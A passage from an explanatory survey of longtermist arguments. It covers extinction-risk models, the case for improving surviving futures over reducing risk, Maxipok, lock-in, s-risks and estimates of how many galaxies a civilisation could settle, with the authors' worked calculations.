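The risk could also fall gradually. In another invented example, the risk in each century is 20 per cent divided by the century's number, counting from this one. That gives 20 per cent this century, 10 per cent in the next, 2 per cent in the tenth and 0.2 per cent in the hundredth. Humanity would have a roughly even chance of dying out within 15 centuries. But if the Earth stayed habitable for a billion years, humanity could expect to last about 430,000 centuries on average, because it would have a 3 per cent chance of surviving the whole period.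 A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth more than 10,000v, even if the value of a century did not grow.

Even the lowest risk in Thorstad's table, 0.01 per cent per century, is a fairly pessimistic assumption about the long run. At that rate, humanity would survive about a million more years on average and have practically no chance of lasting a billion. If later risk fell to one in 100 million per century, the 10 per cent cut would be worth two million v instead of 200v.

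### Three corrections to earlier estimates

Thorstad's *Three mistakes* applies similar reasoning to published figures. Bostrom calculates that removing a millionth of one percentage point of risk saves a hundred million lives, but the risk in his calculation is the cumulative risk over a billion years. Thorstad points out that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires the risk per century to stay below about two in a million. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the pessimists' estimate for this century, and no generation can achieve it alone. A generation that runs a 10 per cent risk adds as much to the cumulative risk as 100,000 later generations running a risk of one in a million each.

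The correction is right about what people today can control. But if later risks were negligible, lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million would raise the chance of surviving the whole billion years by almost as much, and Bostrom's figure would still hold. So whether he made a serious mistake depends on whether this is a time of perils, a period of high risk followed by very low risk.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for pandemics also leaves out background risk, the chance that something other than a biological catastrophe kills everyone. It assumes that humanity lasts another million years if it avoids a biological extinction, and that the $250 billion of spending lowers biological risk in every future century. Thorstad first adds a total risk of 20 per cent per century, and then assumes that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century.

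| Chance of biological extinction per century | Original cost per year of life | With background risk | With background risk, and a cut only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 12.5 cents | $50 | $250 |
| 1 in 7,100 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 1 in 12,500 | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

These are the lowest cost estimates under each of the three models of biological risk. For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. In the original calculation, preventing an extinction saves 10,000 centuries. With background risk at 20 per cent, a lasting cut in risk saves the equivalent of 25 centuries for each extinction prevented this century, and a cut in this century alone saves five. The cost per year of life is therefore 400 times higher for a lasting cut and 2,000 times higher for a cut in this century alone.

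If the total risk instead fell to 0.01 per cent per century after this one, preventing an extinction now would again save about 10,000 centuries on average, and the lowest cost estimate would return to 12.5 cents. The recalculation shows that the original estimate was sensitive to a hidden assumption, but not that the new assumption, a risk of 20 per cent per century for ever, is better.

Thorstad's remaining correction is to the size of the future population. Longtermists often estimate how many people a region could support, while demographers ask how many people will choose to have children. Demographers expect the world population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

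Thirty billion lives are about four present-world centuries. On this projection the future is short and has few people in it, and raising birth rates could do more good than preventing extinction. But on the more promising estimates of risk reduction, preventing extinction would still do more good than saving lives directly. If $1 billion spent on AI safety really cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it would save an expected 300,000 future lives and 80,000 present ones, compared with 200,000 from spending the same money on saving lives directly.

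The projection also assumes that fertility stays at the same low level for many centuries. It might instead recover, either because groups with large families come to make up most of the population or because technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, that children often don't share their parents' preference for large families, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. These replies make a recovery less likely, but even a 1 per cent chance that the population settles at ten billion people per century for a million years would add 10^12 expected lives, more than 30 times the projection. Digital minds might not follow human demography, and Thorstad accepts that his argument makes them more important to anyone who values very large populations.

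### When our influence fades while civilisation expands

Tarsney's model combines growth with uncertainty about how long any influence on the future can last. An existential catastrophe 5,000 years from now would end the benefit of preventing one today. The rise of another intelligent species after our extinction would also end it, because a civilisation would then exist whether or not we had survived. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the probability that today's effort still matters after t years is e^(−rt).

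Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by p, after which settlers spread in every direction. Leaving out the value of life on Earth, which hardly changes the result near the break-even point, the benefit is

p × ∫ (value per star per year × number of stars settled by year t) × e^(−rt) dt

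The number of stars grows with the cube of time at first, but an exponential decline eventually outpaces any such growth, so the total stays finite. While the settlers are still inside the Milky Way, the result is proportional to

p × (value per star) × (speed of settlement)³ ÷ r⁴

Making r ten times smaller therefore multiplies the benefit by 10,000.

Tarsney chooses most of his inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute's summary notes that this tests longtermism against a strong version of the objection. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it would raise its chances by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance of survival by p = 2 × 10^−14. He assumes that each star supports 300 million people, with lives as good as happy lives today, and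 that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light. He admits that the assumption about speed is less cautious than his other choices.

With these inputs, reducing existential risk does more good than public health if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3 per cent per century. Ord's estimate for this century implies a rate more than ten times as high. But Tarsney's r applies only after the next thousand years, and he thinks that if there is a time of perils, it will plausibly be mostly over by then. He is also wary of counting on a decline in risk, because people a hundred years ago couldn't have imagined most of the risks that now worry us.

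The break-even risk changes a lot with the inputs. Thorstad assumes that settlers need a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on to another star, about five light years away. This cuts the speed of settlement to 0.005 times the speed of light and the break-even risk to about 0.15 per cent per century.

A larger p has the opposite effect. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety implies that $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million (p = 10^−8), which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure of 2 × 10^−14. If that applied to survival over the next thousand years, Tarsney's original model would break even at a risk of nearly 50 per cent per century, with most of the benefit coming from life on Earth. Reducing risk would then be the better choice even if risk stayed for ever near Ord's estimate of its present level. The estimate for AI is much less certain than the one for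 public health, but the choice of p matters as much here as any assumption about the distant future.

If humanity never leaves the Earth, the same million dollars would protect far less. With Tarsney's p and six billion people living good lives, the break-even rate is only about one in 100 million per year. Tarsney also considers uncertainty about which future is coming. In his most optimistic scenario, each star supports 10^25 minds, Bostrom's larger estimate. If the later risk is 0.2 per cent per year and this scenario is left out, the public health programmes do tens of thousands of times more good than reducing existential risk. If the scenario is given a probability of one in a million, reducing existential risk does at least tens of thousands of times more good than the programmes.

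Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. On some plausible views of the world, though, it rests on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. One reviewer of his paper might have given such optimistic possibilities a probability as low as 10^−1000, small enough to make their expected value negligible however many stars they involve. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, but he accepts that the available evidence can't settle the matter.

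## The view that the larger gap lies in how good surviving futures are

Thorstad argues that the future has modest expected value because we should expect it to be short. But humanity could also last for billions of years and achieve little of value. If that is likely, people who care about the long term might do more good by improving the futures in which humanity survives than by making survival more probable.

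MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, sets out the case with two numbers. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century, where a catastrophe leaves a future worth roughly nothing. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the value of a best feasible future. Multiplying them gives the expected value of the future:

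expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

MacAskill thinks Surviving is above 80 per cent and Flourishing below 10 per cent. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the future would be worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

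If S is Surviving and F is Flourishing, the ratio between the two gains is

S(1 − F) ÷ [F(1 − S)]

The top three rows of the table are MacAskill's. The others apply the formula to more hopeful estimates of Flourishing.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfecting Flourishing ÷ gain from perfecting Surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 |
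| 80% | 90% | 0.44 |

Because Surviving covers only this century, catastrophes in later centuries lower Flourishing. With Thorstad's 20 per cent risk in every century, Flourishing could be close to zero even if everyone had excellent values, and the remedy would be to reduce the risk in later centuries. MacAskill's case for better values and institutions also depends on the claim that civilisations that last will probably use their resources badly.

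### How a happy civilisation could miss most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many moral outlooks judge the present world to be deeply flawed. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful killings a year. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and environmentalists see the destruction of species. These outlooks can't all be right, but if any of them is, the world has a grave flaw that most people don't recognise or don't much mind. Slavery was once such a flaw, and Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect that wealth alone will remove similar flaws in the future.

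New technology would also raise questions that hardly anyone has had to answer, and often no choice is safe on every reasonable view. If people own digital minds as they now own software, those minds might have far worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get full voting rights, they might soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important. Engineers might also be able to build beings that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or independence. Someone who values friendship and knowledge for their own sake would think it a waste to fill a galaxy with such beings, but someone who thinks only experience matters would think it a waste not to.

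To show how such mistakes could combine, Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, for example happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors,

value = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. In this model, a best feasible future is one at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48. (At the 99.99th percentile, the paper's usual standard, it would be worth about 0.64.) The average future therefore has about 6.5 per cent of the best feasible value, and about 1.5 per cent of futures are mostly-great.

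One bad score can ruin a future that does well on everything else. In one example with six factors, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

On the total view, value does partly multiply like this, because total wellbeing is the number of lives times their average wellbeing, so a vast population with almost no wellbeing is worth almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the future to a person whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression, and who may be closer to the median level of wellbeing than to the best. That comparison supports a large loss, but not the near-total loss that the model gives for a score near zero, since most people with chronic pain and otherwise excellent lives still have lives well worth living.

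The result is sensitive to this and other assumptions. The variants below are new calculations that use five factors and again use the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future.

| Model | Average value | Best feasible value | Average as a share of the best | Futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.48 | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| The same, but no factor can fall below 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 34% | 14% |
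| Factors multiplied, but all equal to one another | 0.17 | 0.995 | 17% | 13% |
| Independent factors, averaged | 0.50 | 0.87 | 58% | 69% |

The variant with equal factors matters because a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also think carefully about population ethics and the use of space. If the factors are independent, a single future is much less likely to get everything right. Multiplication also gives the wrong answer when factors can be negative, since two terrible scores would produce a good one. The model clearly illustrates what a fragile future would be like, but its low average follows from its assumptions, so it can't be evidence for them.

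### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

If surviving futures vary this much, Bostrom's rule Maxipok (maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe) ignores much of what matters. Forethought's 2026 paper identifies an assumption that would justify the rule, which is that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Bostrom himself suggested this assumption, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if it holds and less useful if likely futures vary continuously.

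Forethought calls a precise version of this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high value, and no action can move the outcome outside these two clusters. If the differences within each cluster are also tiny compared with the distance between them, nearly all the good anyone can do for the long term comes from making the high cluster more likely.

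Without Dichotomy, Maxipok can recommend the worse option. In one of Forethought's examples, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every future time. If the future without this government is worth 1 when humanity survives, the expected values are:

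no world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

In Forethought's division of an action's impact, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Someone following Maxipok would count only the existential impact and so choose the government.

A supporter of Maxipok could reply that the danger would probably not end with the century. If terrorists posed the same 1 per cent risk in each of six centuries and the government removed all of it, the chance of survival without the government would be 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, and the government would be slightly better. But the government is better here only because the example now includes more risk, which is no reason to ignore the 5 per cent.

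### Would good civilisations converge on the best path?

Bostrom's argument for Dichotomy suggests that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. Forethought compares this to an object that comes close enough to a planet for gravity to pull it in. Similarly, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent. A low upper limit on value could also support Dichotomy, as could the claim that the best uses of resources are vastly more efficient than almost all others, but Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on either.

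Several things could move a civilisation in that direction. Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts or from errors in reasoning, and very capable AI advisers could help resolve both. They might also answer moral questions that are too hard for humans. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom, and over the past few centuries many societies have turned against slavery and given women more rights.

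Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people's present agreement about what to pursue probably wouldn't last. Health and wealth help people with almost any goal, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what is good in itself. Once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals very precisely, those who want bliss and those who want achievement will have less in common. Forethought compares people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but after a hundred miles they will be far apart unless they are all heading in the same direction.

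Past moral progress is also weak evidence that the future will go well, because people judge the past by values that the same history gave them. Liberal values might have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they could decline if human labour stops being useful. Some past progress also happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

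Even a civilisation that knew what was best might not pursue it. Forethought imagines an immortal dictator with total control who could learn the moral truth and ignore it. Even if believing something is good always motivates people to pursue it, the dictator could avoid learning the truth so as not to change. Competition wouldn't correct the mistake, because there would be no rival societies.

The best answer to indifference may be abundance. Suppose people care about their own consumption, x, and about spending on what is morally good, y, in the following way:

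U = 1,000 ln x + y

If someone's personal consumption is x, each extra unit of it adds 1,000 ÷ x to U, while each extra unit of moral spending adds 1. They therefore spend their first 1,000 units on themselves and the rest on moral aims. With 500 units they spend nothing on moral aims, but with a million they spend 99.9 per cent. In a sufficiently rich civilisation, most resources could therefore go to moral aims even if people's moral concern is slight.

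This argument works only if moral preferences alone keep growing with wealth. But some people might value twice as many years of bliss twice as highly, want to own more galaxies than their rivals, or want to build endless temples to a god who doesn't exist. Forethought also cites some evidence from billionaires, who have about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent real return, that would yield $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that return. This evidence is weak, since billionaires may hope to give more later and have far less than people would in a civilisation with a galaxy's resources.

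If there is a moral truth to converge on, Forethought thinks it may be so strange that people who learn it will not want to act on it. If morality instead depends on what each person would value after reflection, people could reach different answers depending on where they start and how they reflect. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, and so about how to use almost every star.

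### When only some people want what is best

A civilisation can do well without agreeing on everything. Different groups might control different regions of space, and the value of the future could then lie anywhere between the two clusters that Dichotomy describes. On the linear view, if one group controls 10 per cent of the stars and makes the best use of them, while the others create nothing of value, the future achieves about 10 per cent of the possible value. Increasing that group's share to 11 per cent would add another percentage point. On MacAskill's figures, adding one percentage point to Flourishing is worth eight times as much as adding one to Surviving.

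Trade could help a great deal. If most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a minority wants to fill the universe with happy lives, the minority can take all the other galaxies and both groups get nearly everything they want. Forethought considers such trades the most promising route to a mostly-great future. They work less well between groups whose preferences are all linear in resources, because each group wants every star for its own purpose. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. So if one person in a hundred is altruistic and everyone has equal resources, altruists might start with about a tenth of the bargaining power in that group, but some of them would still have mistaken values.

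Bargaining also creates a risk of extortion. For example, someone who cares little about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If some people carry out such threats, even on a small scale, the losses could be enormous on views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Majority rule might also forbid the things that a minority correctly regards as most valuable.

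MacAskill once put Flourishing below 1 per cent. The arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate closer to 10 per cent, and further study lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. With Surviving at 80 per cent, that range gives a ratio between 36 and 76. None of these figures is measured, and someone more hopeful about trade could reasonably put Flourishing at 50 per cent, which would reduce the ratio to 4.

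### Whether anything short of catastrophe lasts

Even if surviving futures differ enormously in value, perhaps nobody alive now can affect which one comes about. Extinction is permanent, but the effects of a constitution or a moral campaign might fade within a few centuries.

Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* compares lasting changes by graphing the value humanity produces per year. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and an action's worth is the area it adds. This method requires value to add up over time, so it doesn't fit views that put a limit on the total.

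The table gives his formulas for some simple changes, along with an invented example. In the example, humanity produces 1 unit a year today, soon reaches 1,000 a year, and stays there until it dies out after a million years.

| Change | Value added | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Progress comes a year early, but the end date stays the same | (final value per year − present value per year) × 1 year | 999 |
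| Progress and the end date both come a year early | −(present value per year) × 1 year | −1 |
| Every year is better by 0.1 units | 0.1 × duration | 100,000 |
| Every year is better by 0.1 per cent | 0.001 × average value per year × duration | 1 million |
| The chance of surviving near-term risk rises by a factor of 1.001 | 0.001 × average value per year × duration | 1 million |

Bringing progress forward does little because the gain doesn't grow with the length of the future. Permanently speeding up progress is not much better in this example, since civilisation already spends nearly all its time at its final level. A permanent proportional improvement, which Ord calls an enhancement, is worth exactly as much as an equal proportional rise in the chance of survival. Raising the chance of survival from 80 per cent to 80.08 per cent is worth the same as making every future year 0.1 per cent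 better.

Real enhancements are hard to find, though. If a scientist makes a discovery that somebody else would have made 20 years later, the world gains at most a 20-year head start. The same may be true of many moral reforms. Ord thinks reducing existential risk can more easily make a lasting difference because existential catastrophes are irreversible by definition.

In the world government example, the answer depends on how long the harm lasts. If it lasted for less than a fifth of humanity's future, and value were spread evenly over time, the government would reduce the future's value by less than 1 per cent, so accepting it to remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be worthwhile. Following Maxipok would then be right even though surviving futures don't fall into two clusters.

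Forethought points out that even someone who thinks the effects of everything except extinction fade away should not adopt Maxipok. Maxipok counts permanent dictatorship among the catastrophes to prevent, but on this view no dictatorship is permanent. Someone who holds this view should instead maximise the chance that civilisation survives. Some AI safety work would then matter much less, because an AI that killed all humans might carry on a civilisation of its own.

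Forethought doubts that only extinction has lasting effects, and describes two ways in which values or institutions could become almost impossible to change. First, the people who control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, could order it to enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, AI systems can make exact copies of themselves, store backups in many places and check whether their goals have changed. Second, the division of space could be permanent. Star systems are so far apart that a group might be able to defend its territory against a much richer attacker, so whoever settled a region first could keep it.

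Earlier events could also have permanent effects this way. A dictator who can hold power for only ten years might use that time to gain another twenty, and then acquire AGI before the twenty years are up. Forethought thinks lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

In 2023, Greaves and Tarsney were less convinced. They saw no clear mechanism that would make improvements in values or institutions last, as there is with extinction. They also noted that enormous numbers of talented people have spent thousands of years trying to change values and institutions in many conflicting directions. Forethought's account of AGI offers a possible mechanism, but it depends on forecasts about technology and politics. Such a mechanism would also give everyone else who wants to shape the future a stronger reason to compete.

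Most of the interventions for which Greaves and Tarsney find a fairly robust case are ways to reduce existential risk from technology. They include indirect measures in this category, such as training forecasters, preventing wars between great powers and bringing poor countries' health systems up to international standards. They also find two plausible candidates outside it. One is patient philanthropy, in which donors invest their money for a long time before giving it away. The other is promoting space settlement, since each year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach.

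Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about efforts to improve values and institutions. The estimates rely on subjective probabilities with little evidence behind them. Greaves and Tarsney suggest a possible reason for caution, which is that weak evidence should change our views only a little if we start out fairly confident that any one choice hardly changes the long-term future. The same caution would apply to the more speculative work on existential risk.

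### Futures that are worse than extinction

So far, Flourishing has been an average over futures with positive value. But some surviving futures could be worse than extinction, for example if people created vast numbers of suffering digital minds or carried out threats against one another. Writers in this field call the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering an s-risk.

The expected value of survival is more easily negative if ordinary surviving futures are far from the best. In another invented example, the other surviving futures average 10 per cent of the best feasible value, and a terrible future is as bad as the best is good. If the terrible future has probability q given survival, the expected value of survival is

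(1 − q) × 0.1 − q

This is negative when q is above about 9 per cent. In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that, given moral uncertainty, suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If the weight is five, the terrible future counts as −5 and the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. With the same weight, the threshold would be about 15 per cent if the other surviving futures averaged 90 per cent of the value of the best.

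If the value of survival were negative, preventing extinction without changing what follows would be harmful in expectation. Improving the surviving futures would then prevent suffering directly, and it might also make survival worth having.

Maxipok also works badly in these cases if extinction and permanent dystopia both count as existential catastrophes. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of extinction by two percentage points but raises the chance of the terrible future by one. The total risk of catastrophe falls by one point, so the policy is an improvement under Maxipok. But if an ordinary surviving future is worth 0.1 and the terrible one −1, the policy adds 0.001 in expected value through the first and loses 0.01 through the second. It therefore does ten times as much harm as good, even without giving extra weight to suffering.

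Different beliefs about the range of possible futures support different priorities. OscarD (2024) describes three cases in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*. A significant chance of very bad futures favours work on s-risks. If bad futures are very unlikely but good ones vary hugely in value, turning moderately good futures into astronomically good ones may matter most. If near-term extinction is fairly likely and the surviving futures are all moderately good, preventing extinction comes first. OscarD knows of no strong arguments for any particular distribution of futures and suspects that beliefs about it rest largely on intuition.

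MacAskill expects terrible uses of resources to be less common than missed opportunities for good ones, and he notes that many people who worked on s-risks concluded they didn't know how to reduce them. He tentatively favours work on making good futures better. But a rare outcome can still dominate the average if it is bad enough.

### In defence of reducing existential risk

MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view. The ratio of 36 compares completely solving two problems, and nobody can completely solve either. If a sum of money would remove a hundredth of this century's existential risk, that would be worth 0.02 per cent of the best feasible future on his figures. To match that, the same money would have to raise Flourishing from 10 to 10.025 per cent, on average across all surviving futures and for as long as civilisation lasts. Because there is no reliable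 way to tell whether a campaign has achieved this, he claims only that work on Flourishing is comparable in priority to work on Surviving.

Work on survival also has broader support. A conservative Christian and a utilitarian may both want to prevent an engineered plague, even if they disagree about almost everything a good future would contain. If each instead spent money promoting their own values, some of their efforts would cancel out. But people already have selfish reasons to avoid dying in a catastrophe. MacAskill expects long-term flourishing to be more neglected, so an extra person working on it might achieve more.

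A world that only just avoids extinction is more likely than average to be badly governed or vulnerable to the next danger, so the future saved by preventing extinction may be less valuable than average. MacAskill takes this point from the economist Philip Trammell. In a comment on OscarD's post, Vasco Grilo goes further, arguing that preventing extinction mainly shifts probability to slightly better futures, such as those in which humanity dies out a little later. OscarD replies that the probability should spread over all the other futures unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. A 20 per cent risk in every century would be such a reason, but a time of perils that is about to end would support OscarD's view.

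Humanity can change its mind about space or digital minds only if it survives, so survival is especially important to people who don't yet know what the best future would be. MacAskill largely shares this concern. He wants humanity to aim for a state he calls viatopia, in which existential risk is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully and keep many futures open.

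Some of the measures Forethought recommends follow the same reasoning, including treaties on space or digital rights that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond the Earth, and agreements to slow the development of AGI. People can support these measures without agreeing on what an ideal civilisation would do, which avoids much of the conflict that makes it hard to promote particular values. Their effect would still depend on whether governments kept to them once breaking them became profitable.

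## How much a civilisation from Earth could reach

The earlier examples assume that humanity could reach 10^22 star systems. On the linear view, any error in that number changes the estimated value of survival by the same proportion.

### Why there is an edge

Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the space between groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out what this means for travellers if dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, as the standard cosmological model assumes. On that assumption, distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

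A simplified calculation, which assumes the regular doubling starts today, shows why this creates an edge. On a map that places every galaxy at its present distance, a light ray leaving Earth now crosses about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years. Because space keeps stretching, the ray crosses half as much of the map in each subsequent 12 billion years as in the 12 billion before, so it never gets beyond 17.3 billion light years. Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion, because space is now expanding proportionally faster than it eventually will.

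Ord estimates that about 17.5 billion galaxies lie within this distance, which he rounds to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. They make up less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe and contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Recent work uses 10^22, the middle of that range in orders of magnitude. With 20 billion galaxies, that implies 500 billion stars per galaxy, about twice as many as the Milky Way has, so the figure may be somewhat high.

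About three galaxies become unreachable every year, or one part in five billion of those reachable now. Delaying setting out by a million years would put 0.02 per cent of them out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain reachable.

These figures assume travel at almost the speed of light. At a constant 10 per cent of that speed, settlers would get a tenth as far and so reach a thousandth as many galaxies. Keeping the speed constant would also take repeated boosts, since the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. The first column below applies Ord's method to his 17.5 billion galaxies. The second comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), in which the probes coast all the way. The columns differ partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies,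 which are less than half as common as the galaxies in Ord's count.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached at constant speed | Galaxies reached by coasting |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 80% | 9 billion | 760 million |
| 50% | 2.2 billion | 120 million |

Such differences help explain why older estimates are lower. Pablo (2022) reports on the EA Forum that Bostrom's range was 10^18 to 10^20 stars. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, gives 4 × 10^20 stars.

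The edge depends on dark energy behaving as the standard model assumes. If its density fell quickly enough, there would be no edge, though most matter might decay before travellers arrived. If its density grew, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. When Ord wrote, measurements fitted the standard model but could not rule out the alternatives.

### A plan for settling every galaxy

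Armstrong and Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to know how much energy it would take to send a machine to every reachable galaxy. Each machine, which they call a replicator, would land on a planet or asteroid and build copies of itself from local material. The copies would settle the rest of the galaxy. The plan assumes that over the next few thousand years people will learn to do whatever nature can do and will be able to automate any task.

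The energy would come from the Sun. Starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, machines would mine the planet and turn half its mass into mirrors and other collectors in orbit around the Sun. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next. If each batch took five years to process, taking Mercury apart would take about 31 years, and the machines would remove most of the mass in the last four.

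Electromagnetic guns would then launch the probes, which would need no fuel to accelerate. They would still have to carry rockets to slow down, and the fuel required rises exponentially with speed. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram replicator, noting that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. They also repeat the calculation for a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980.

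| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed | Mass of each probe (30 g replicator) | Probes launched | Launch time (30 g) | Launch time (500 t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 230 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

The launch times assume that the project uses all the energy from the solar collectors, and they allow for losses in the collectors and the guns. Armstrong and Sandberg don't expect anyone to do this. They argue that a civilisation that lasted a million years and spread to a few stars could power the project with its spare energy.

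They acknowledge that their least cautious assumption may be that the fission rocket uses 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available from its fuel. At 50 per cent, each probe would be about 100 times heavier by their formula, at roughly 3,500 tonnes. The launch would still take only two days, up from half an hour, so the total energy would still be very small by astronomical standards.

### Doubts about settling other stars

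It is much less certain that the probes would work. Nobody has built a machine that can land on bare rock and make a complete copy of itself, let alone one that weighs 30 grams. The case for astronomical value depends on solving such problems because it assumes that space settlement is possible, as the forum post *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours* notes.

Dust is a serious danger at these speeds. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that an unshielded probe can fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre, and they send 40 to each galaxy so that one can be expected to arrive. The number needed rises exponentially with the cross-section, so by their formula a probe with ten times that cross-section would need about 10^15 launches per galaxy.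 The 35-tonne fission probe is slower and faces less danger, but even if it were as dense as uranium, it would have to be a rod 18 kilometres long to have a cross-section of one square centimetre. The heavier probes would almost certainly need shields, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention but leave out of the calculation.

The machines would also have to last a very long time. Ord calculates that light would need more than 30 billion years to reach the farther half of the accessible galaxies. Clocks on a probe launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light would run about seven times slower, but the probe would still age more than four billion years on the way. Settlers could instead travel from one group of galaxies to the next, with flights of only millions of years, but this would require many more generations of copying. Each generation could introduce errors, and Ord warns that the civilisation's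 values might change beyond recognition. Spare probes would protect against accidents to individual probes, but not against a design flaw that they all share.

Travel would be harder for biological people. A ship with a human crew and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes, and the crew would have to live together for many generations. Ord expects journeys between galaxies to be particularly hard for biological humans. Machines could perhaps grow people from stored genetic information after landing, but they would also have to raise the first children. Estimates of biological populations in other galaxies therefore depend on advanced machines too.

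These doubts would have to be very strong to make the expected number of stars small. If settling other galaxies has a 1 per cent chance of success, expected resources fall from 10^22 to 10^20 star systems. If only travel within the Milky Way is possible, about 250 billion stars remain. On the linear view, that cuts the value of the best achievable future by a factor of 40 billion. If the upper limit, H, is a billion present-world centuries, the loss makes almost no difference, because our galaxy has more than enough stars. Someone who accepts that limit need only assume that humanity can settle a few billion fairly close stars, which requires no flights lasting billions of years.

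### From starlight to lives

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumed that a tenth of the reachable stars have a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. With 10^20 stars and lives of a century each,

10^20 × 0.1 × 10^9 × 10^7 = 10^35 lives

This is a minimum, since artificial habitats could hold many more people than planets. His minimum for digital minds is 10^58 lives. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, describes these figures as perhaps the closest that earlier work came to estimating the expected number of future lives.

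The digital estimate starts with the energy cost of computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T uses at least

E = kT ln 2

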